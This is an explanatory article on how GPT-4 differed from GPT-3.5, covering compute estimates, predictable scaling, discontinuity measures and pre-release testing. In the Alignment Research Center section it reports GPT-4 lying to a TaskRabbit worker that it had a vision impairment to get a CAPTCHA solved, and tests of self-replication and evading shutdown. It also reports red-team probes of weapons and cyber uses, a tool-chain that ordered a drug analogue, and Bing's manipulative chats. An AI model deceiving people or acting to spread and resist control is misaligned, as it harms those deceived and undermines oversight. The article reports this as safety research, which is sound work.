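# The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

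## What counts as a model generation and as a discontinuous jump

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models from the American company OpenAI. Such models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. GPT-3.5 is a family of models from 2022, one of which powered the chatbot ChatGPT when OpenAI opened it to the public on 30 November 2022. GPT-4 followed three and a half months later, on 14 March 2023, and the gap between the two became the standard example of what a new generation of AI can bring. People still disagree about how large the gap was and how suddenly it appeared, partly because "generation", "jump" and "smooth" each have more than one meaning.

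### How developers train and test a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and pre-training is the first and largest. A training program runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained specifically to answer requests.

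Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that until about September 2024 most language models used a hundred times more computation in pre-training than in post-training.

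Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It normally includes only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. For models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pre-training accounts for nearly all of it.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from during or after training. Developers test checkpoints to see how a training run is going. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen says that OpenAI often stops a run, studies what is happening and starts it again, as it did with GPT-4. Staff can therefore learn a good deal about a model long before anyone outside the company uses it.

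Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. A single benchmark cannot distinguish between two models that both fail nearly every task, or two that both get nearly every task right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one capability score, on a scale that sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. METR, a testing organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length here means the time people need to do the task.

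### What the numbers in the names meant

A generation is a step in a model series large enough to get a new whole number. At OpenAI, whole numbers long corresponded to increases in compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute historically grew about a hundredfold with each one, and people at OpenAI have described the same convention. *GPT 4.5*, third-party notes on a talk about how the company trained that model, quotes a speaker describing "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment".

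If a full version number means a hundredfold increase in compute, half a number should mean a tenfold increase, since two tenfold steps multiply to a hundredfold. This fits what Chen told Kantrowitz when asked why OpenAI had not called its new model GPT-5. He pointed to the step from 3 to 3.5 as the pattern, spoke of an order of magnitude, and said that the new model landed where a 4.5 should. By this measure, the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was half a generation, and the full generation began with GPT-3 in 2020. Many people who first met the technology through ChatGPT had never used GPT-3, so they saw only the half step.

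The custom was looser than these figures suggest. Chen's order of magnitude included efficiency improvements as well as compute, whereas Epoch AI's hundredfold refers only to raw operations. Better methods can achieve the same result with fewer operations, so the two measures can differ for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because new post-training techniques let a smaller model do better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose the number after seeing the model, partly based on how good it judged the model to be.

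### Smooth in compute, stepped in time

Suppose that a model's score on some test depends on compute alone, and follows a smooth S-shaped curve:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 1)))

Here x is the number of tenfold increases in compute over the first model, so x is 0 for the first model, 1 for a model with ten times its compute and 2 for one with a hundred times. Suppose also that a company's compute grows tenfold a year and that it trains and releases only two models, two years apart.

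| Month | Compute (first model = 1) | Score a model trained then would get | Best score the public has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 12 | 2 |
| 12 | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| 18 | 32 | 88 | 2 |
| 24 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

The third column has no abrupt changes, while the fourth shows no progress for two years and then jumps from near zero to near perfect. Both correctly describe the same invented company. Real companies are in a similar position. A large training run takes months and a great deal of money and usually produces one released model, so progress can be smooth relative to compute but still arrive in steps over time.

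The same problem occurs in real data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep S-curve can look like a break. It plotted many more models on four tasks that earlier work had classed as "emergent", meaning that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale, and the apparent breaks became smooth curves. The researchers could often forecast where the steep part would come using only models that scored slightly above chance.

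How steep the curve is depends on what one measures. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) had already drawn the contrast: a model's general performance, averaged over a broad body of text, improves predictably with scale, while its performance on one specific task can shoot up without warning. Marking schemes add to the effect. If a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time solves about 11 per cent of such problems, and one at 98 per cent solves about 82 per cent. (This assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which they seldom quite are.)

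Leaps as large as the one in the table are nonetheless rare. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that a literature search found only a few tasks on which a model went from chance to above 90 per cent in one step of scaling. One was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for problems that trip up language models, on which GPT-4 made the leap. Outside estimates put GPT-4's compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so even this case leaves a wide range of compute between the two models unsampled.

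Checkpoints could fill in such stretches, but few outsiders get to see them. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of fully open models, notes that developers who publish only their models' weights release the final checkpoints, while fully open projects also publish earlier ones. *How2Everything* (2026) scored checkpoints of an older Olmo model, with seven billion weights, on a test of how-to instructions. The model scored 0.1 near the start of pre-training, 7.1 about a fifth of the way through and 10.4 at the end. Mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, raised the score to 22.3, and post-training raised it to 27.4. Someone with only the finished model could measure only the final score. More than half of that score was gained after pre-training, so smooth improvement with compute is most plausible while the training method stays the same.

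In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken partway through a long training run did consistently worse than models that had completed a shorter run on the same amount of data, both on general language tasks and on mathematics. A half-trained GPT-4 would therefore probably have understated what OpenAI could have released at that size.

### Why it matters whether progress jumps

Researchers have long disagreed about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or abruptly, which affects how to prepare for it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases its plans on the assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. It does not assume that they rise smoothly over calendar time, since those inputs may themselves grow faster. If the assumption holds, developers can test safety methods on existing models, fix mistakes and strengthen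 their defences before the next increase. The less predictable the increases, the wider and more burdensome the safety margins must be, until they become impractical. The plan can handle sudden gains if they are moderate, rare and confined to narrow skills. It would have the most trouble with a sudden improvement in almost everything at once, which is how GPT-4 struck many people.

### Counting a jump in years

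AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, published *Discontinuous progress investigation* in 2015 and last substantially updated it in 2020. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend suggested. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came, which makes very different fields comparable. A discontinuity is substantial at ten years and large at a hundred.

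AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure the size of a jump in years. The calculation needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. The researcher decides whether those points look more like a straight line or exponential growth, calculates how long the old trend would have taken to reach the new point, and subtracts the years that actually passed.

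In an invented example, the best sorting machine handles 10 parcels a minute in 2000, 20 in 2005 and 40 in 2010, so the record doubles every five years. In 2012 a new machine handles 320. Going from 40 to 320 takes three doublings, or 15 years at the old rate. Only two years have passed since the last record, so the discontinuity is 15 − 2 = 13 years, which is over the threshold. If the same machine had appeared in 2020, the discontinuity would be 15 − 10 = 5 years and would not count. Under this rule, a long standstill followed by a catch-up is not a discontinuity, even if it feels dramatic at the time.

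The choice of curve can matter more than the data. A straight line through the parcel figures gives an average gain of 3 a year, so the extra 280 parcels would represent about 93 years of progress and the discontinuity would be 91 years instead of 13. AI Impacts found a similar effect with the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. The group therefore also judges whether a discontinuity is "robust", meaning that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. It found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more in 38 trends, and judged only 20 of them robust. It had picked the trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so even these figures are best read as a loose upper bound.

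Nuclear weapons brought a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. In the collection's two AI cases, neither AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 made a jump of at least ten years.

A threshold of ten years' progress is hard to meet in a fast-moving field. A measure that doubles every six months would have to reach about a million times its trend value. A benchmark capped at 100 per cent, on which the best score had been rising ten points a year, could not show a ten-year jump. A model could be two years ahead of trend, which is a long time in AI, and still fall short of the threshold.

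The rule also depends on what outsiders know. AI Impacts records the best result known at each date, and if it knows only that progress happened between 2010 and 2015, it enters the progress under 2015. For language models, this normally means using the release date. If a company holds a new model back for longer than it held back the previous one, the gap between their releases is longer than the gap between their completion, so the jump looks smaller in years. Unreleased models in between make the jump look larger, because it then includes their gains.

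## How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained, 2021 to August 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. The company has disclosed little about the training, and nearly all of that appeared at the launch. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that it had spent two years rebuilding its "deep learning stack", the hardware and software on which it trains its models, and had designed a supercomputer for the purpose with Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. The rebuilding therefore began around March 2021, within about a year of GPT-3's release.

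### GPT-3.5 as a test run

About a year before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the new system. Staff then fixed some bugs and improved what the company called its theoretical foundations, but OpenAI gave no details of either. They trained GPT-4 next, and OpenAI said the run was more stable than any it had done before.

A rehearsal is useful because a developer cannot experiment much with its largest model and must choose settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, based on what worked in smaller runs. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together. Others are hard to notice because a model trained with a slightly faulty program still learns, but less well than it should. A run of intermediate size can expose such problems while they are still fairly easy to fix.

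The start date of GPT-4's training is not public. In its post introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said that the underlying GPT-3.5 model finished training in early 2022. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, a blogger's review of his own forecasts, combines this with the August date and infers that training GPT-4 took four to seven months. Gwern estimated about six months in a comment on *GPT-4*, Robert_AIZI's (2023) summary of the launch, published a day after it. Both estimates assume that OpenAI started training GPT-4 almost as soon as GPT-3.5 was finished, so the run was shorter if the bug fixing took a while.

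Robert_AIZI also wondered what "finished training" meant, since OpenAI kept improving the model afterwards. It most likely meant that pre-training ended in August and that most of the post-training and testing came later.

### Why GPT-3.5 has no single date

OpenAI released the GPT-3.5 family over the course of a year, at first under other names.

| Model | Release | Main training step | OpenAI's label at release |
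|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | Pre-training on text and code | Codex |
| text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | Fine-tuning on good answers | GPT-3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | RLHF | GPT-3 |
| ChatGPT's first model | 30 November 2022 | RLHF on conversations | GPT-3.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1 March 2023 | Further tuning for chat | GPT-3.5 |

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces the models back to code-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered for writing computer code. OpenAI fine-tuned it on examples to make text-davinci-002, then used RLHF to make text-davinci-003, and from that developed gpt-3.5-turbo. The data-labelling company Scale AI, in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, gives the same account of how text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differ. The examples for text-davinci-002 included answers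 written by people and model answers that people had rated highly.

OpenAI presented the first two models as new versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its programming series, and did not suggest in its announcement that they were half a generation ahead. A user's forum post from the time, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, dates the announcement to 15 March 2022. OpenAI's main news was that the models could edit a text or insert passages into it. In the discussion under the company's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a reply on its behalf added that text-davinci-002 had been trained on data up to June 2021 and so had more information about Covid.

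The name GPT-3.5 reached the wider public only with ChatGPT. AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not announced it before, and gave the company's definition of GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Developers had already been using models in the series for eight months. On the day after ChatGPT's launch, Wiggers (2022), in *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*, compared text-davinci-003, as an example of GPT-3.5, with text-davinci-002, as an example of GPT-3. The newer model told better jokes and wrote better verse, and its answers were about 65 per cent longer. But both models belonged to GPT-3.5 and shared a base, so these differences came from post-training rather than from a step between model versions.

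The time between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 therefore depends on which GPT-3.5 release one counts from. GPT-4 came out a day short of a year after text-davinci-002, 104 days after ChatGPT and 13 days after gpt-3.5-turbo. The two main training runs ended roughly half a year apart. The familiar figure of three and a half months is the gap between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, not a measure of how quickly OpenAI got from one level of ability to the next.

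### Nearer tenfold than a hundredfold

The forecast *GPT-4 Predictions* quotes Epoch AI's figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3's training compute. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI derives the GPT-4 estimate from the training hardware and the length of the run, and marks it as low-precision.

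Such a derivation multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. The table lists 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for GPT-4. Each can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second, though chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia reported reaching 41 to 42 per cent of peak speed when training its Nemotron-4 model on newer chips. At 40 per cent, 25,000 A100s would need about 78 days to perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That fits between early 2022 and August, with time left to fix bugs.

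OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's size or training compute, but estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 limit how much compute it could have used. The table below shows how much compute GPT-3.5 would have used, as a multiple of GPT-3's, if GPT-4 used 10 or 100 times as much as GPT-3.5.

| Estimate for GPT-4 (FLOP) | GPT-4 ÷ GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 ÷ GPT-3 if the last step was tenfold | GPT-3.5 ÷ GPT-3 if the last step was a hundredfold |
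|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 × 10²⁴ (low end) | 26 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (central) | 67 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| 4.4 × 10²⁵ (high end) | 140 | 14 | 1.4 |

If GPT-4 used a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the central estimate implies that GPT-3.5 used a third less than GPT-3. That would be an odd choice for the test run of a system built to train a much larger model. A hundredfold increase becomes possible only near the top of the interval, where GPT-3.5 would have used barely more compute than GPT-3.

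On the central estimate, GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. This is somewhat less than the customary hundredfold increase for a full version number, although the interval is wide enough to include it. If the increase had been split into two equal steps, each would have been about 8.2-fold, and GPT-3.5 would have used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This matches the outside estimates of roughly tenfold and the custom of a tenfold increase for half a version number. If GPT-3.5 used more than about 2.1 times GPT-3's compute, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was less than about 32-fold, which is closer to tenfold than to a hundredfold on a logarithmic scale.

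### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The company cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

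OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3 and most other language models, and that it accepts images as well as text. OpenAI trained the model on publicly available and licensed data, most of which ends in September 2021. It reported that it had deliberately included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It also reported that portions of the BIG-bench benchmark had got into the training data by accident, so it left BIG-bench out of its published results.

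The rest comes from leaks that OpenAI has not confirmed. According to the most detailed leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), some of them more than once. Reports also describe it as a "mixture of experts", a network divided into parts, only a few of which process any given token. This design lets a model store a great deal without using all its parameters at every step.

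Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so if all 1.8 trillion parameters had worked on all 13 trillion tokens, the run would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly seven times Epoch AI's central estimate. The figures match that estimate if about 270 billion parameters were active at a time, as one would expect of a mixture of experts. This match is only weak support for the figures, since Epoch AI's information about the hardware may come from the same leaks. The *Retrospective* instead estimated 300 to 500 billion parameters from GPT-4's estimated compute and its score on a knowledge test. That method used tables made for ordinary networks, in which every parameter is always active, so it could not have revealed a much larger total.

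### Predicting the loss

OpenAI disclosed more about "predictable scaling", its effort to make the results of large training runs predictable from small ones. If staff know how well a model should perform after training, they can judge whether the full-sized run is working properly.

They first predicted the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −log p, and its loss on a whole text is the average over all the words. The *Retrospective* puts GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's test text at about 1.2 bits per word. A model that gave every correct word a probability of about 44 per cent would have the same loss.

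For the test text, OpenAI used its own internal program code, which it had kept out of the training data. It then assumed that loss depends on training compute as follows:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because no model can predict text perfectly. The other term shrinks as compute grows, because its exponent b is negative, and it equals a at GPT-4's compute.

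OpenAI fitted the three constants to models it had trained by the same method as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The actual loss fell very close to the predicted curve.

To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose that three small models, each trained with a hundred times the compute of the one before, end with losses of 2.262, 1.796 and 1.502.

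| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Loss | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 2.262 | |
| 0.000001 | 1.796 | 0.466 |
| 0.0001 | 1.502 | 0.294 |
| 0.01 | 1.317 (predicted) | 0.185 |
| 1 | 1.200 (predicted) | 0.117 |

The second improvement is 63 per cent of the first. Under the formula, this percentage stays the same for each further hundredfold increase, so the next two improvements are 0.185 and 0.117, and the full-sized model should finish with a loss of 1.200. If the improvements kept shrinking this way, the loss would approach 1.0, which is c. The other constants are a = 0.2 and b = −0.1.

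Leaving out the irreducible term would make the predicted loss too low. Someone who assumed that each hundredfold increase in compute cuts the whole loss by the same percentage would apply the last measured cut, 16 per cent, twice and predict 1.05. When the real run ended at 1.20, the engineers would mistake the gap for a bug and search for it.

### Predicting coding ability

Loss is useful to engineers but does not tell anyone what a model can do. OpenAI therefore also tried to predict results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. A problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that work. The law for a set P of problems was:

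−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

The left side is the average logarithm of the pass rate across the problems in the set, with the sign reversed. It is zero for a model that always succeeds and large for one that usually fails. On the right, α and k are positive constants, so the value falls steadily towards zero as compute grows. OpenAI fitted this law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

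If we use natural logarithms and invented constants of α = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the typical pass rate is 0.7 per cent at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, 14 per cent at a thousandth and 61 per cent at full compute.

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which a few hard problems can lower sharply. A model that passes one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent has an ordinary average of 45.5 per cent but a geometric mean of 9.5 per cent. The law therefore does not directly predict the HumanEval score that developers usually publish.

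The law also requires problems that small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of zero is not a finite number and very low pass rates are hard to measure. OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then registered predictions for GPT-4 before training was complete, using only information from before the run.

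The published plot shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 fell short of the prediction. OpenAI did not explain the shortfall, but it noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, even when the average over many problems improves. Outsiders cannot verify when OpenAI made its predictions, because it published them together with the results and did not publish the fitted constants.

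GPT-4's improvement on Hindsight Neglect was harder to predict. The task tells a model how a bet turned out, then asks whether the bet was a good one given the odds. It was among the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, because the outcome increasingly misled models as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong direction. OpenAI did not report registering a forecast for this task, and presented it as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict.

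### What OpenAI could have known beforehand

By the time the run started, OpenAI could have known roughly what GPT-4's final loss would be and how well it would do on most HumanEval problems. Gathering the evidence took little compute. On Epoch AI's central estimate, a run with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would use less than one per cent of what GPT-3 had used, and the 25,000 chips would finish it in about eleven minutes at the speed assumed above. The general improvement in text prediction was therefore no surprise inside the company, and OpenAI did not need GPT-3.5 to forecast it.

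OpenAI could not tell from the loss which skills GPT-4 would have. It published no advance forecasts for the professional and school exams that later drew so much attention. It said it was only starting to develop methods for predicting more interpretable measures, and that it hoped to register forecasts across various capabilities before future large runs. The HumanEval method works only for abilities that small models show at least occasionally, so more small runs would not help predict an ability that those models never show.

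Forecasting the base model's performance also didn't tell OpenAI how the finished product would behave. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, OpenAI found the GPT-4 base model only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was much better after RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, however, the base model did as well on average as the version with RLHF. Most of that ability was therefore probably already present in August 2022, though OpenAI had to test the model to measure it.

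## GPT-4 before its release, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI had a trained GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. ChatGPT came out midway through that period, running on GPT-3.5, and the people who tried it that winter had no way of knowing that OpenAI already had a stronger model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins recruiting outside testers |
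| August or September 2022 | OpenAI shows the model to Bill Gates |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public, on GPT-3.5 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches a Bing chatbot that runs on an early GPT-4, without naming the model |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs its last reported internal tests on the launch version |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that Bing has been using it |

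GPT-4 kept changing during these months. OpenAI ran one of the exams in its published results, a biology olympiad paper, on a version from 16 December. It ran most of the others on versions from 23 February and 1 March.

### The demonstration to Bill Gates

Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay republished by the human resources association SHRM, he recalls challenging the company in mid-2022 to train a model to pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a university-level test for American school pupils, without preparing it for the specific questions. He expected this to take two or three years. At a meeting in September, according to the passage Zee News quotes, the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote outstanding answers to six open-ended ones. Business Insider, reporting on a podcast in which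 Gates described the demonstration, dates it to August and calls the model ChatGPT, which did not yet exist.

Gates was impressed that OpenAI had needed only a few months. However, GPT-4's training was probably well under way when he set the challenge, so OpenAI probably spent those months finishing and demonstrating the model. His account is better evidence of how early GPT-4 had the ability than of how quickly OpenAI developed it. OpenAI later reported that the GPT-4 base model answered 98.3 per cent of AP Biology multiple-choice questions correctly, which is also 59 out of 60. The version with RLHF scored slightly lower.

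### What the expert testers found

More than 50 outside experts eventually "red teamed" GPT-4 for OpenAI, meaning they deliberately tried to make it fail or do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks released with it, lists their fields, which included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

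OpenAI kept this work quiet. Rachel Freedman, a researcher who had early access, recalls in *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies* that she signed an agreement not to disclose that the programme existed. She thought it had only five to ten researchers, far below OpenAI's total, so she may have known about only part of the effort or belonged to a smaller programme alongside it.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) reports that specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons took part in months of testing GPT-4 for the worst possible uses. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would have set an attacker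 back, and longer answers were more likely to be wrong. The testers could not get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances.

The cybersecurity testers had similar results. GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in a program if the code was short enough for it to read at once, but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It drafted deceptive emails well once a tester had supplied background on the target.

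One chemistry tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a supplier's catalogue and a synthesis planner. Given a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier required a university or laboratory address. The drug posed no danger in this test, but OpenAI noted that someone could use the same method to find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The test also showed that GPT-4's usefulness depended partly on its tools, which were bound to improve after release.

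Heather Frase, who tested GPT-4 for criminal uses, later said through her research centre, CSET, that systems behave differently once people use them in the real world, and called for a public register of incidents. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, also a tester, told the Financial Times (2023) that connecting ChatGPT to other companies' services risked taking humans "out of the loop". Another tester told the paper that GPT-4 had resisted recommending conversion therapy, even when the tester posed as a religious person.

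Nathan Labenz joined the testing as an OpenAI customer. His company, Waymark, had been building on OpenAI's models for at least a year and had joined a programme for business users in early 2022. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he recalls the testing as exciting but also "scary, strange, and confusing". He told 80,000 Hours a year later that he had been worried enough about OpenAI in late 2022 to have contact with its board. By the time of that interview, he thought the situation had been better than it had seemed to him as a tester. Testers saw an unfinished model and little of what the company planned to do about it, so their alarm is only weak evidence about the released product.

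### What the Alignment Research Center could and could not test

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. It put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop.

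The tasks included tricking a particular person into giving up information, installing another language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI's account is unclear about how much ARC's staff guided the earlier steps, so the example is stronger evidence that GPT-4 could come up with a useful lie than that it could carry out the whole scheme alone.

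ARC concluded that the versions it had tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. It could not fine-tune them for the task, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 before either had happened. ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, published its own update on the work on 17 March, three days after the release.

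Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research also had an early version, which they tested on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published about a week after the release, they argued that one could reasonably see the model as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities like a person's. This conclusion was much bolder than ARC's, but the two groups had asked different questions. A model can solve a wide range of separate problems and still fail at a long project in which each step depends on the last. Much of the Microsoft evidence also consisted of examples the researchers had chosen, and outsiders could not use the same version to repeat them.

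### Bing as an unannounced preview

Microsoft presented its new Bing on 7 February 2023 at an event attended by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fortune (2023), Altman said the product drew in part on lessons from the GPT models. Until GPT-4's release, Neowin (2023) reported, Microsoft would say only that Bing used its own "Prometheus" model together with a next-generation one, which many people guessed was GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed this on 14 March, when its vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote, in a post quoted by GeekWire, that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the past five weeks (that is, since 7 February) had already tried an early version of GPT-4.

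Many people therefore had access to GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. Within about two weeks of the launch, Microsoft said that more than a million people in 169 countries had access. They could not easily judge the model, because Microsoft (2023) had designed Bing to base its answers on highly ranked web pages, and it was hard to tell what came from GPT-4 and what came from the search engine. Bing became known less for its ability than for its strange conversations. In the most famous one, as Fortune recounted, the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

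Some people may have used GPT-4 even earlier. Fortune found a post on Microsoft's support forum from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, in which a user complained that a Microsoft chatbot had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Other users in India had apparently used the same chatbot, and Futurism wrote that a Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm the early testing. None of this established which model was involved, but in April 2026 the New Yorker reported that it was GPT-4, citing more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to a summary in Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting.

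Microsoft has said that the joint board, whose procedures date from 2021, did review GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the Indian test. If the New Yorker's account is right, some members of the public used GPT-4 before anyone used ChatGPT.

### From GPT-4-early to GPT-4-launch

OpenAI's system card compares GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had minimal safety training, with GPT-4-launch, the version released in March. The testers had GPT-4-early and several versions between the two. OpenAI did not focus on the base model because the experts had found it hard to use effectively.

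Most of the change came from RLHF. OpenAI trained a second model on people's rankings of GPT-4's answers and used its predictions of what people would prefer as the reward. After this training, GPT-4 was unreliable on dangerous requests, partly because the instructions given to the rankers had not covered every case. OpenAI therefore added another reward. A copy of GPT-4 read each request and answer and used a written set of rules to classify the answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or harmful content. GPT-4 earned the extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

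The early version of GPT-4 was too permissive in some cases and too strict in others. It outlined how to make a bomb, which the later version refused to do, but it wouldn't tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version warned of the health risks and then suggested places to look.

OpenAI used two methods to reduce false statements. For general facts, it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong and had people compare them with alternatives. For tasks where the model should stick to a given text, it had GPT-4 list the invented details in its own answer, rewrite the answer without them and check again, up to five times. OpenAI then used the original and corrected answers together as a training example.

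| Measure | Comparison | GPT-4 after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests for forbidden content | GPT-3.5 | 82 per cent less often |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests | GPT-3.5 | 29 per cent more often |
| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | GPT-3.5: 6.48 per cent | 0.73 per cent |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | An earlier version: about 30 per cent | About 60 per cent |
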